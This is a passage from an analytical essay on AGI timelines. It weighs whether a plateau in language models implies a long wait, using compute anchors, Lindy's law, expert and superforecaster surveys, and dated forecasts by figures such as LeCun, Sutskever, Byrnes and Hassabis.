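Ord also describes a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't, because the experts say that no eruption is credible too. Someone who hears that dangerous AI is "probably decades away" and ignores the chance that it comes sooner makes roughly the same mistake. The volcano is more urgent, because its 20 percent chance is for one year rather than ten, but a town with a 20 percent chance of an eruption within the decade would still need an evacuation plan.

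The figure of 31 years depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate, which is convenient but has little other support. If somebody still has to find the new method and then develop it, the chance in the first year or two must be lower than average. After that it might rise, as computers get cheaper and more people join the search, or fall, if researchers use up the promising ideas and investors lose patience. (Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that estimates how long something will last from how long it has lasted already, gives a falling rate.) If the chance for the first decade is still 20 percent but the yearly rate doubles at the start of each new decade, the median wait shrinks to about 20 years. If the rate halves each decade instead, the total chance never gets above 36 percent, so there is no median, and AGI by this route probably never comes. All three forecasts give the same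 chance for the next ten years, so people who disagree only about the median may be disagreeing about what will happen as late as the 2050s.

### Whether "a decade anyway" is a leftover belief

The best objection is that the 20 percent is unjustified. A commenter raised it in 2025 under Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes expects language models to fall short but still gives "probably 5 to 25 years" for superintelligence. The commenter replied that the success of language models is the only reason anyone holds very short timelines, and that without it there is "no compelling reason" to expect a much better paradigm in the next five or ten years. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm for intelligence, if there is one. If language models show some intelligent behaviour and then stall, that doesn't mean researchers are one simple insight away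 from real intelligence. Language models might invent the better paradigm themselves, but they would presumably have to become as good as human researchers first, and they wouldn't if they had stalled. The commenter concluded that a plateau would be "a big sigh of relief".

Later in the exchange, the commenter said that everyone seemed to keep forecasting AGI within about ten years, even when they assumed progress would stall. The commenter thought this mistake was a "cached belief", a conclusion that people keep after they have lost the reason for it. For example, someone reads about chatbots in 2023 and decides that AGI is ten years away. Later they decide that chatbots are a dead end, but they don't change their forecast.

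The history of forecasts gives this objection some support. Ord reproduces a graph by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours of the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus. Over five years, as language models took off, the expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5. If language models shortened the forecasts, then a forecaster who decides they are a dead end should explain why their own forecast doesn't go most of the way back to 50 years.

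*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue, contains a similar complaint. One speaker tries to reconstruct the reasoning of people who expect AGI within a few years. On this reasoning, AI keeps performing new tasks, and although it may still do much worse on truly novel ones, research programmes already under way will soon produce designs that succeed on those too, because the trend has held so far. The speaker thinks even this summary is too charitable to many confident forecasters. The reasoning depends on the trend continuing, so anyone who used it and then accepted that progress had plateaued would have to redo their forecast from scratch.

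A more careful version of the objection is that if language models fail despite an enormous effort, that is some evidence that general intelligence is hard to build, in which case their successors will probably struggle too. Another invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose we start out thinking that AGI is equally likely to be fairly easy or hard to build. Language models have an 80 percent chance of being enough in the easy case and a 20 percent chance in the hard case. If they aren't enough, a successor has a 40 percent chance of arriving within ten years in the easy case and a 15 percent chance in the hard case.

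The prior chance that AGI is easy and language models fail is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the prior chance that AGI is hard and they fail is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If they fail, the chance that AGI is easy therefore drops from 50 percent to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20 percent. The chance of a successor within ten years is 40 percent if AGI is easy and 15 percent if it is hard, so the overall chance is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 20 percent. A forecaster who still gave even odds that AGI is easy after the failure would get 27.5 percent.

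On those numbers, keeping an outdated belief is a real but modest mistake. The error grows if a successor is less likely in the hard case. If the chance there is 2 percent instead of 15, the correct forecast is just under 10 percent and the careless one is 21 percent. So the objection matters more if a forecaster thinks the problem might be extremely difficult.

A forecaster therefore needs to justify the 20 percent estimate with a reason that would hold even if language models had stalled, though none of this shows that the right number is close to zero.

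### The price of a human lifetime of computing

The reply to the commenter offered such a reason, starting from the cost of computing power. Computers have recently become cheap enough to do as much calculation in one training run as a human brain does, very roughly, in a lifetime. The reply's estimate of that amount was 3 × 10²³ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). In 2025 a run of that size cost about $200,000, and the reply's forecast was around $30,000 five years later. That is an almost sevenfold fall, or a halving every 22 months.

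The comparison comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which tried to forecast advanced AI from the amount of computation it took to produce intelligence in nature. Scott Alexander explains it step by step in *Biological Anchors*. One anchor is a human lifetime. The forecaster estimates how much computation the brain does each second and multiplies by the number of seconds it takes to grow up. For instance, if the brain does 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, then thirty years, or about a billion seconds, gives the reply's figure of 3 × 10²³. The estimate of operations per second could be wrong by a factor of ten or more either way, since nobody knows exactly what in the brain counts as an operation. The forecast is the date when the forecaster expects somebody to be able to afford a training run of that size.

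The method assumes that someone trains the whole AI in one big run. According to Alexander, Cotra thinks AI may be more likely to come from many interacting projects, as the Industrial Revolution came from many interacting technologies. She still finds the single-run estimate useful as an upper bound on how long AI will take, but she also gives reasons to treat it as a lower bound, so she compromises by using it as her central estimate.

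By this measure, enough computing power has been available for a while. Training GPT-4, mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a figure from the research group Epoch that Byrnes cites. That is nearly seventy human lifetimes of computation, yet GPT-4 was not a general intelligence. So a lifetime of computation is not enough without the right method.

The argument in the reply is that, even if human-scale computing isn't enough by itself, AGI might arrive around the time when researchers can afford many experiments at that scale, plus some much larger training runs. Price matters because it determines how many ideas people can test. With $10 million, a laboratory could pay for 50 lifetime-sized runs in 2025, and more than 300 at the expected later price. In the 1990s, a researcher could have had the right design and never found out, because computers couldn't run it at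 a size where it would have done anything interesting. That obstacle is going away whether or not language models plateau, and the chips that companies bought for language models will be available for other experiments.

The first commenter found this plausible but not compelling, and asked why one human lifetime should be the right comparison. Evolution produced the brain that does a lifetime's learning, so a fair count might include all the computation that went into evolving it. Cotra's report has an anchor for this, at about 10⁴¹ operations. The commenter wanted a figure closer to that on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies by ten, but not necessarily the full amount.

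The choice makes a large difference. The table below shows when a single run would cost $100 billion, an arbitrary limit on what anyone would spend, if the prices in the reply keep halving every 22 months. It leaves out better algorithms, which would make the dates earlier.

| Amount of computation | Operations | Cost in 2025 | Years until it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | $200,000 | 0 |
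| Halfway on a logarithmic scale | 1.7 × 10³² | $115 trillion | 19 |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | $67 billion trillion | 72 |

Nobody should trust a price trend to hold for 72 years, but the table shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of comparison. A forecaster who accepts the lifetime comparison thinks computing power is no longer the obstacle. One who accepts the evolutionary comparison can expect to wait until about the end of the century, and one who can't decide between them ends up around the 2040s.

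The reply gave evolution less weight because evolution is "insanely inefficient". It tests a change over animals' whole lives, by which of them have more offspring, and it can't work out why a change failed. The commenter answered that evolution also had far more data to learn from than a single lifetime provides. Both points are fair, but the two anchors partly measure different things. The lifetime figure estimates the computation needed to train a mind once somebody has the design, while the evolutionary figure estimates what it took to find the design by blind trial and error. Human researchers have to find a design too, but they do it largely by thinking, and nobody knows how to convert that into operations. The lifetime argument is therefore decent evidence that researchers now have enough computing power to recognise the right method when they try it, but much weaker evidence about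 when they will think of it.

The two commenters ended up closer than they began. The second thought that these considerations alone should not raise anyone's probability of AGI within ten years above about 25 percent, and gave around 20 percent "if progress fizzles", depending on how it fizzled. Both agreed to put some weight on each anchor. The first then said that perhaps they didn't disagree, because the objection had been aimed at people who expect AGI in about a decade regardless, and not at those who give it a 20 percent chance.

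The 20 percent estimate is still only one person's judgement. Cheap computing is a reason to think the probability is well above zero, but 20 percent can't be calculated from a cost of $200,000, and a careful person could estimate 5 percent or 35 percent from the same facts. At a constant rate, the median wait would be 135 years at 5 percent per decade and 16 years at 35 percent.

A forecast could easily move across much of that range depending on why progress stalls. If language models stall because they lack one specific ability that everyone can identify, researchers will know what to look for. If they stall because a financial crash leaves the laboratories without researchers, the search will slow down. If they stall for reasons that nobody understands, that is the best evidence that the problem is hard. "Language models plateau" covers all of these cases, so it can't support a single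 estimate.

### Whether a 25-year wait calls for preparation now

Byrnes thinks much of this precision is beside the point. To him, many people seem to believe either that language models will reach AGI within a couple of years or that the whole subject is "stupid hype", and he finds this insane. Even if AGI is 25 years away, he thinks it warrants urgent planning now, because people plan that far ahead for climate change, infrastructure, their health and their retirement. He adds that on a 25-year timeline he would be much more likely to die from superintelligence than from all other causes combined. That last claim depends on his very pessimistic view of whether anyone will be able to control such a system. Readers who don't share that view can ignore the claim and still accept his comparison with other long-term planning.

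However, the comparison makes early preparation look a little more promising than it is. Someone saving for retirement knows what the money will be for, and climate planners know which gases to cut, but nobody knows what a successor to language models will look like. People could easily spend their effort making the wrong kind of system safe. Byrnes replies that he expects the next paradigm to resemble the brain, which people can study today. That works if he is right about the paradigm, but otherwise much of the work may be wasted, just as he fears that safety research on language models will be.

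Some preparation depends less on the method. Ord lists founding research fields and organisations, training students, and building careers in government, all of which take years to produce results. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", which is now a field with hundreds of practitioners. Work like this has to start early because it compounds. Ord also warns against plans that depend on details of the present. Nine years ago there were no large language models, and in another nine the leading companies, governments and core technology may be different. A law written around the size of today's training runs might be useless against a successor technology that needs far less computing power.

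There is also a case for waiting. Later researchers will know more about the problem and have better tools. Money spent on AI safety this year can't go to work on malaria or nuclear weapons, which are already problems. Warnings that come too early can also exhaust the public's patience, and Ord thinks that people who worry about AI may lose credibility if many years pass without the changes they talked about. But he argues against waiting because so few people work on the problem now that each additional person probably makes more difference than they would later.

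If we knew that dangerous AI was exactly 25 years away, a sensible planner might spend the first decade training people and leave much of the technical work until the second.

Nobody can guarantee that dangerous AI is decades away. If we assume a constant yearly chance of arrival and a median of 31 years, a planner who waits ten years before starting to prepare has a 20 percent chance of starting too late.

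## What sceptics of language models forecast

Several of the people most convinced of the limits of language models have put dates on AGI or something close to it. If those limits implied a long wait, these people should expect one. LeCun's dates leave room for a very long wait, but most of the others' ranges start within about five years and end within 25.

### The dates they give

LeCun has made separate forecasts for new AI architectures and for human-level AI. In January 2025 he predicted that a new generation of architectures would emerge within three to five years, so between 2028 and 2030. This could happen while human-level AI was still a long way off. In 2024 he put human-level AI at least a decade away, and in July 2025 he thought it possible within a decade but more likely later. He gives no latest date, so his view is compatible with human-level AI arriving in 2035 or several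 decades from now.

In a November 2025 interview, Patel asked Sutskever how long it would take to get a system that learns as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result. "I think like 5 to 20," he said, meaning years. He had already predicted that current methods would go some distance and then "peter out", and he admitted that nobody knows how to build what has to come next, but he evidently doesn't think this rules out 2030. His forecast is hard to score because he attached no probability to the range. If he meant an 80 percent range with the remainder split evenly, he sees a 10 percent chance of arrival before late 2030 and a 10 percent chance of arrival after 2045.

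In June 2025, Byrnes forecast that superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, was "probably 5 to 25 years" away. Patel, a milder sceptic, mainly objects that models can't learn on the job. Forethought reports that his median date for AI that can learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person, in any white-collar work, is 2032.

Hassabis has changed his forecast the most. In January 2026, according to Kahn, he thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs and gave it "five to 10 years", with a 50 percent chance of arriving within the decade. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site The Paper, reports his later forecasts. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take one. By October he said two to three years, which Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now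 Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) also reports. The far end of his range moved from 2036 to 2029 in nine months, while he kept the same demanding definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. The Paper gives progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs, as one basis for the new date, but doesn't mention the breakthroughs he had thought AGI might need.

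Andrej Karpathy, a programmer who helped to found OpenAI, changed his mind even faster. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that in October 2025 Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". That remark was about programming and gave no new forecast. Ten years could still prove right for agents that can run a shop, which Wiblin says they were still bad at in July 2026.

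| Person | When | Event | Forecast | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 2024 | Human-level AI | At least a decade | 2034 or later |
| LeCun | January 2025 | New AI architectures (a method, not AGI) | 3 to 5 years | 2028–2030 |
| Byrnes | June 2025 | Superintelligence | Probably 5 to 25 years | 2030–2050 |
| Patel | 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as a person does | Median 2032 | 2032 |
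| Karpathy | October 2025 | AI agents that work properly | Another decade | About 2035 |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person, then surpasses people | 5 to 20 years | 2030–2045 |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 5 to 10 years | 2031–2036 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The same | 2 to 3 years | 2028–2029 |

Some other remarks by prominent critics sound like forecasts but don't predict when AGI will arrive. In 2024, François Chollet complained that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI "by five to 10 years", a remark that *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated this October. He was comparing the real world with one in which researchers had not all rushed into language models, and he gave no arrival date for either. If anything, the remark suggests that he thinks AGI is close enough for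 a delay of a few years to matter. Gary Marcus called *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligence destroys humanity, a "work of fiction", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, but a critic could say that whether they expected AGI in 2035 or in 2090. Richard Sutton's criticism of language models is about how machines should learn, and he could be right about that no matter when AGI arrives.

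The table shows that doubting language models doesn't commit a person to thinking dangerous AI is many decades away. Byrnes is extremely sceptical of them, and he still allows for superintelligence in 2030. But the table can't show that he or anyone else in it is right. They may not have fully worked out what their doubts imply, as Byrnes's commenter suspected when he complained of cached beliefs.

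### Who expects a longer wait

Some of the best-supported late forecasts come from people who weren't chosen for their doubts about language models. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

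The institute requires an AI system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. More than half of the panel must then agree that such a system exists. A single occupation in which AI fell short could therefore delay the date for years after AI had taken over most office work.

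The median years also leave out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100. The median expert gave 80 percent to its arriving by then and, on that condition, 25 percent to its arriving by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying gives the overall chances:

> by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 percent
>
> by 2050: 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent
>
> by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent

These figures are rough, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. They imply that AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. This panel is a better authority for "probably decades away" than any of the sceptics in the table. But the same answers imply a one in five chance of AGI, very strictly defined, within about thirteen years.

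Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) is the most carefully argued forecast of a long timeline. Writing in April 2025, when he was at Epoch AI, Erdil put his median date for the full automation of remote work at 2045, with around a 30 percent chance of it happening within ten years. His argument is mostly about economics and does not depend on language models having limits.

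Erdil first asks how much AI would earn if it did all the work that people can do remotely. Wages make up about 60 percent of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. He estimates the worldwide figure at roughly $20 trillion. He then uses the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia to measure how fast the AI industry is approaching that figure. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing by the same percentage every year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But from early 2023 it had grown by a fairly constant amount, about $20 billion in annualised revenue each quarter. At that rate, $80 billion a year, it would take about 250 years.

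Erdil thinks the truth is somewhere in between, because very fast growth usually slows as an industry gets bigger. The revenue of internet companies doubled about every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. A similar slowdown would turn eight years into a few decades.

He gets a similar date from computing power. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ operations per second, roughly ten times his estimate for all human brains combined. He considers this a natural point for AI's work to overtake human work in economic importance, because he expects AI to need at least as much computation as the workers it replaces.

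One commenter objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, not what they get out of it. That is a fair criticism, though spending can lag behind ability as well as run ahead of it. The evidence so far also goes against the forecast. According to Wiblin, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700 percent in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's growth then slowed to about 47 percent in the third quarter, but at that rate its revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Erdil could reply that the 1990s looked similar. According to Forethought, his own forecast has moved earlier since 2023, though his median this year was still 2045.

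Even a single forecaster's dates vary widely with the event being forecast. In a conversation described in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median for American economic growth above 5 percent a year is around 2055 to 2060, at least ten years after his date for remote work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both suggested in September 2026 that AGI was already here, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them defined it. Somebody could accept both Brockman's date and Erdil's, because one is about what GPT-6 Astra can do and the other is about the economy.

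### How "long" came to mean ten or twenty years

Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in her newsletter *Rising Tide* that "long" timelines have become remarkably short. Before ChatGPT, she recalls, people with short timelines saw a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, and wanted to start preparing at once because preparations might take just as long. People with long timelines replied that there was no sign of it in the next 30 years or so, and that researchers should work on present problems such as bias and surveillance. Toner thinks this was a perfectly sensible debate. Since then, people with short timelines have started talking about the next few years, and many with long timelines have adopted the 10 or 20 years that their opponents used to defend.

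She cites an 8,500-word post from 2016 justifying a greater than 10 percent chance of advanced AI by 2036. The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which are among the more cautious of 2026, imply a chance of about 20 percent by 2039, which would have been a bold claim in 2016.

The argument that the limits of language models make dangerous AI far off relies on an older use of "long timelines" to mean decades. When a sceptic who expects AGI in 15 years and one who expects it in 50 both say that it is nowhere near, a listener may assume they agree. But people used to cite a 15-year timeline as a reason to start work on safety.

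A reader of Toner's essay objected that timelines have shortened only among people in technology circles. When somebody asked a room of computational physicists two months earlier whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The objection is partly right. Erdil mentions that the economist William Nordhaus still thought AI might need more than 100 years to surpass people at almost everything, and says most of the world would find his own estimate of 20 years aggressive. But being good at physics doesn't make someone good at forecasting AI, and the physicists answered before AI began to prove famous conjectures.

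Within those circles, the two camps' forecasts also overlap more than their slogans suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a median forecast of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But Forethought reports that his 80 percent range runs from 2027 to after 2050. Sutskever's and Byrnes's full ranges for their own milestones fall within it.

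### How far to trust the dates

LeCun and Sutskever each run a company that is looking for a successor to language models. Such founders gain from saying that today's leading method will fail and that another will succeed before investors lose patience, and a forecast of five to twenty years fits that message. LeCun made the forecasts in the table while he still worked at Meta, so he wasn't yet raising money for AMI Labs, though he was already arguing for the same research. Hassabis and Brockman work for companies that sell language models, and they also gain from forecasting near dates. Byrnes has no product to sell, but a safety researcher's work looks more urgent if the danger is close.

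Forecasters don't always predict what would suit their business. In 2025, the year of his long forecast, Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all white-collar jobs, as Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) reports. A reader can reasonably discount the near end of a founder's range, but it would be a mistake to replace it with a distant date, because an interested party's forecast still provides some evidence, though weak, for an early date.

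The people in the table are also not a representative sample of those who doubt language models. They are famous, give interviews and have been willing to name a date. A researcher who thinks AGI is 80 years away has little reason to found a company to build it, and few journalists will ask her when it is coming. The average date in the table therefore means very little. Proper surveys avoid this problem, but their forecasts shift quickly and span wide ranges. Researchers asked thousands of AI scientists in 2022 and again in 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Forethought, the predicted wait was about 30 percent shorter in the second survey, and the combined forecasts still had 80 percent ranges that ran from years to centuries. Todd (2025) concludes that no experts can simply tell everyone else the date, and that different groups of experts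 have different weaknesses.

Past forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about AI's prospects. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that standard in July 2025. This year's panel may also be underestimating progress, though by less. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR estimated the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

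Bold forecasters have also done badly. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks eleven of the most prominent public predictions. Five had come due by September, and four of those were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared LeCun's Turing Award, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected agents to join the workforce that year, and Amodei had thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code. The one correct prediction was that AI would win the Olympiad gold medal, which the superforecasters had nearly ruled out.

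The misses were not equally bad. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was writing 80 percent of its code, so Amodei's forecast looks more premature than foolish, at least for his own company. The forecast about radiologists was further off, since they still have jobs. The score is also somewhat unfair to bold forecasters. Cautious predictions seldom make headlines, so a list of well-known predictions will include many that are too bold, and predictions with near dates are tested first. A prediction that AGI will not arrive before 2050 can't be confirmed until then, though it can be proved wrong sooner if AGI arrives.

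Forecasters also tend to change their minds together. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks people who have published at least two precise forecasts, including Erdil, Hassabis and Kokotajlo. Between 2023 and early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved them later and only one moved them earlier. From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their dates moved them earlier. Some of this is a reasonable response to the same news. But a good forecaster shouldn't be able to guess the direction of the next revision, because any reason for the guess should already be in the forecast. Yet FutureSearch admits to having a fair idea of which way the next revision will go.

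This record is a good reason to widen the sceptics' ranges at both ends. Sutskever's "5 to 20" years would then include both 2028 and 2055.

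## How large the next change must be and how often such changes come

AI methods have changed several times. Along with forecasters' judgements, the gaps between those changes offer a rough guide to how long a successor to language models might take. The estimate depends heavily on how big a change must be to count.

### The family tree of language models

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander lists the main discoveries that led to today's systems. Neural networks date from the 1950s, and the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers, from 1967. Modern deep learning followed in 2010, and the transformer and the language model in 2017. In 2022 developers used people's ratings of answers to turn language models into chatbots, and in 2024 they got models to reason step by step. Alexander treats this history as a family tree in which all of today's chatbots share a recent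 ancestor, while the last common ancestor of a chatbot and some very different neural network may be half a century old.

The tree gives "new paradigm" a more definite meaning. The further back a successor branches off, the less it shares with language models and the bigger the change. The successors that critics have in mind branch off at very different points:

| Proposed successor | What it would share with language models | Where it would branch off |
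|---|---|---|
| A language model with an addition, such as lasting memory or continual learning | Nearly everything | After 2024 |
| A different deep learning system, such as LeCun's world model | Deep learning, and perhaps the transformer | Between 2010 and 2017 |
| A learning method unlike deep learning, possibly the brain's | At most the general idea of a neural network | Before 2010 |

The one or two breakthroughs that Hassabis thinks are missing would probably belong in the first row. The change Byrnes predicts would belong in the third if the brain's method turns out to be as different as he expects. Marcus's proposal is harder to place because he wants to combine deep learning with symbolic AI, which isn't on the tree.

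Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one. He thinks it will probably also use deep learning, which he considers a reasonable way to reproduce something like the brain's learning on computer hardware. The argument for neural networks is fairly good, though the brain shows only that one kind of neural network can be generally intelligent, and its neurons only loosely resemble the units in a deep network. The argument for deep learning is weaker, because nobody knows how the brain learns.

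A small change to language models can still take a long time to work out. Continual learning looks like a modest addition, but researchers described its main obstacle, catastrophic forgetting, in the late 1980s and still have no general solution. A much larger change could need only one good idea.

### Whether reasoning models were a new paradigm

The reasoning models of 2024 are hard to classify. They were an extension of earlier models in that developers kept the transformer and pretraining and added more training with rewards. But they also gave developers something new to scale, the computing power a model uses to think about each question, at a time when bigger pretraining runs seemed to be bringing smaller gains than before. Alexander says new paradigms have been useful in the past because they let scaling continue after it stopped producing results efficiently with an older method,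 and by that test reasoning models count as a new paradigm.

Whether a critic who said in early 2024 that language models were about to hit a limit would have been right depends on what counts as a language model. If the term covers only networks that get nearly all their ability from pretraining, the critic would arguably have been right, but a successor appeared within the year, so the limit made little practical difference. If the term also covers models that learn long reasoning from rewards, the critic would have been wrong.

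A sceptic can therefore make step 1 of the argument easier to defend by defining language models narrowly. But this weakens step 2, because the successor might then be a modest extension that arrives in months. Under a broad definition, a successor has to be really different and could well take longer, but the sceptic then has to rule out every extension of language models in step 1, including those nobody has tried. The argument is invalid if the sceptic uses the narrow definition to show that language models will fail and the broad one to show that their successor is far away.

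### Lindy's law

Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate the wait for the next big change, which he expects to be about as long as the time since the last one of similar size. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so he expects something equally revolutionary in about nine more. For a change as big as deep learning, he expects to wait sixteen years.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, another of Alexander's essays, explains the intuition with geysers. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers reads on a sign that one last erupted 100,000 years ago. Another eruption within the hour would be a remarkable coincidence. If the sign says instead that the geyser erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour seems likely.

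The formula follows from treating the rate of change as constant but unknown, as Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows. Suppose that new paradigms arrive at random, at a rate of *k* per year. The chance that none arrives in *T* years is then e^(−*kT*). Nobody knows *k*, so suppose that every value from zero up to some high limit *K* is equally likely. Averaging over all of them gives

> chance of no change in *T* years = (1 − e^(−*KT*)) / *KT* ≈ 1 / *KT*

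where the approximation is good once *KT* is large. If *a* years have already passed without a change, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is the value for *a* + *t* years divided by the value for *a* years. *K* cancels out, which leaves

> chance of waiting more than *t* further years = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

Although the rate of changes stays the same, the expected wait grows with time because a long period without a change is evidence that changes are rare.

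The chance of a change within *t* years is therefore *t* / (*a* + *t*), which reaches 25 percent when *t* is a third of *a* and 50 percent when *t* equals *a*. For a change as big as the transformer, *a* is 9, so the chance is 25 percent within three years and 50 percent within nine. For a change as big as deep learning, *a* is 16, so the chance is 25 percent within about five years and 50 percent within sixteen. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a change of this size should put the chance of finding it in the next three to five years at one in four.

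Alexander doesn't mention the long waits that the same formula allows. It gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years for a change as big as the transformer, and more than 48 years for one as big as deep learning. The distribution has such a long tail that the average wait is infinite. Alexander can fairly use the formula against anyone who is sure that the next paradigm is decades away, but it still gives that outcome a substantial chance.

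### How far to trust the estimate

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula in a different way and tested it on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running on one day in 1993. According to Ord, 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within Gott's 95 percent confidence range. The test was easier to pass because that range is wide, with a play's remaining run predicted to last between one thirty-ninth of its current age and 39 times that age. For a nine-year-old paradigm, the range is about three months to 351 more years.

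In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Caves (2008) argues that the usual derivations of Gott's rule are flawed. Gott assumes that an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a thing's life. Caves accepts this for things of unknown age, but argues that once the observer learns the age, the prediction depends on what they already believed about how long such things last. Learning the age only rules out shorter lifetimes. He would use the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale.

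One of his examples is the Chicago White Sox baseball team, which in 1996 had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave the team a 10 percent chance of winning by 2005. Treating it as an average team in a league of about thirty gave 26 percent. The team won in 2005. Knowing the number of teams was more useful than knowing how long this one had gone without a title.

AI researchers know the dates of several past advances, and *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) derives a formula that can use them. In its example of earthquakes in Chile, if *n* more earthquakes have followed the first over *T* years, the chance of none in the next *t* years is (*T* / (*T* + *t*)) raised to the power *n*. Three more of Alexander's landmarks have followed deep learning in 16 years, so the formula gives a median wait of about four years for the next landmark of any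 size. Starting from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 adds one landmark and 43 years, and raises the median to about eleven. The second estimate is longer because it includes a period when AI research went decades without a comparable advance on this branch, partly because computers were too slow. A forecaster has to judge whether such a period could come again.

The dates are a problem because people choose landmarks in hindsight. When the transformer appeared in 2017, it looked to many like a better way of translating text. Someone applying Lindy's law a year later would probably have counted from deep learning and predicted another eight years, even though the next big change had already happened. Another such change could already have happened now, in which case the wait is shorter than the formula implies. The formula can also predict too short a wait, because Gott's argument assumes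 that people ask their question at a random moment. Interest in AI's next paradigm is greatest during a boom, which tends to come soon after a breakthrough, when *a* is unusually small.

A third difficulty is that the rate may change. Researchers could use up the easy ideas, so that each new paradigm takes more work than the last. Alexander answers that fields also attract more researchers as they grow, and that the two effects usually balance, so the time between advances stays about the same. Because the number of AI researchers has grown exceptionally fast, he expects progress to be quicker than Lindy's law predicts and calls the law "a useful upper bound".

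Ord's paper lets us calculate how much this matters. If the yearly rate rises or falls as a power of the time since the last change, and only its overall scale is unknown, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years after *a* years without a change is *a* / (*a* + *t*) raised to a power that depends on how the rate changes. If the growing number of researchers has the larger effect and the rate rises in proportion to the time elapsed, that power is 2, and the median wait after nine years falls to less than four. If ideas run out and the rate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the time elapsed, the power is one half and the median rises to 27 years, so Alexander's bound holds only if the growth in researchers has the larger effect.

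The gaps on his tree shorten after 2010, from seven years to five and then two, but this is weak evidence for his view because the later landmarks are also smaller changes and any history includes more detail about recent years. Even in the example where ideas run out, the chance of a change as big as the transformer within ten years is 31 percent. The law does not predict the date of the next paradigm well, but a forecaster would need a definite reason to put the ten-year chance close to zero.

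### When one change is not enough

Lindy's law estimates when something as important as the transformer will come along, but that may not be the change AGI needs. It might transform robotics but leave AI unable to run a business, or it might solve only one of two problems that both need solving. LeCun speaks of needing a few breakthroughs, and Hassabis spoke in January of one or two.

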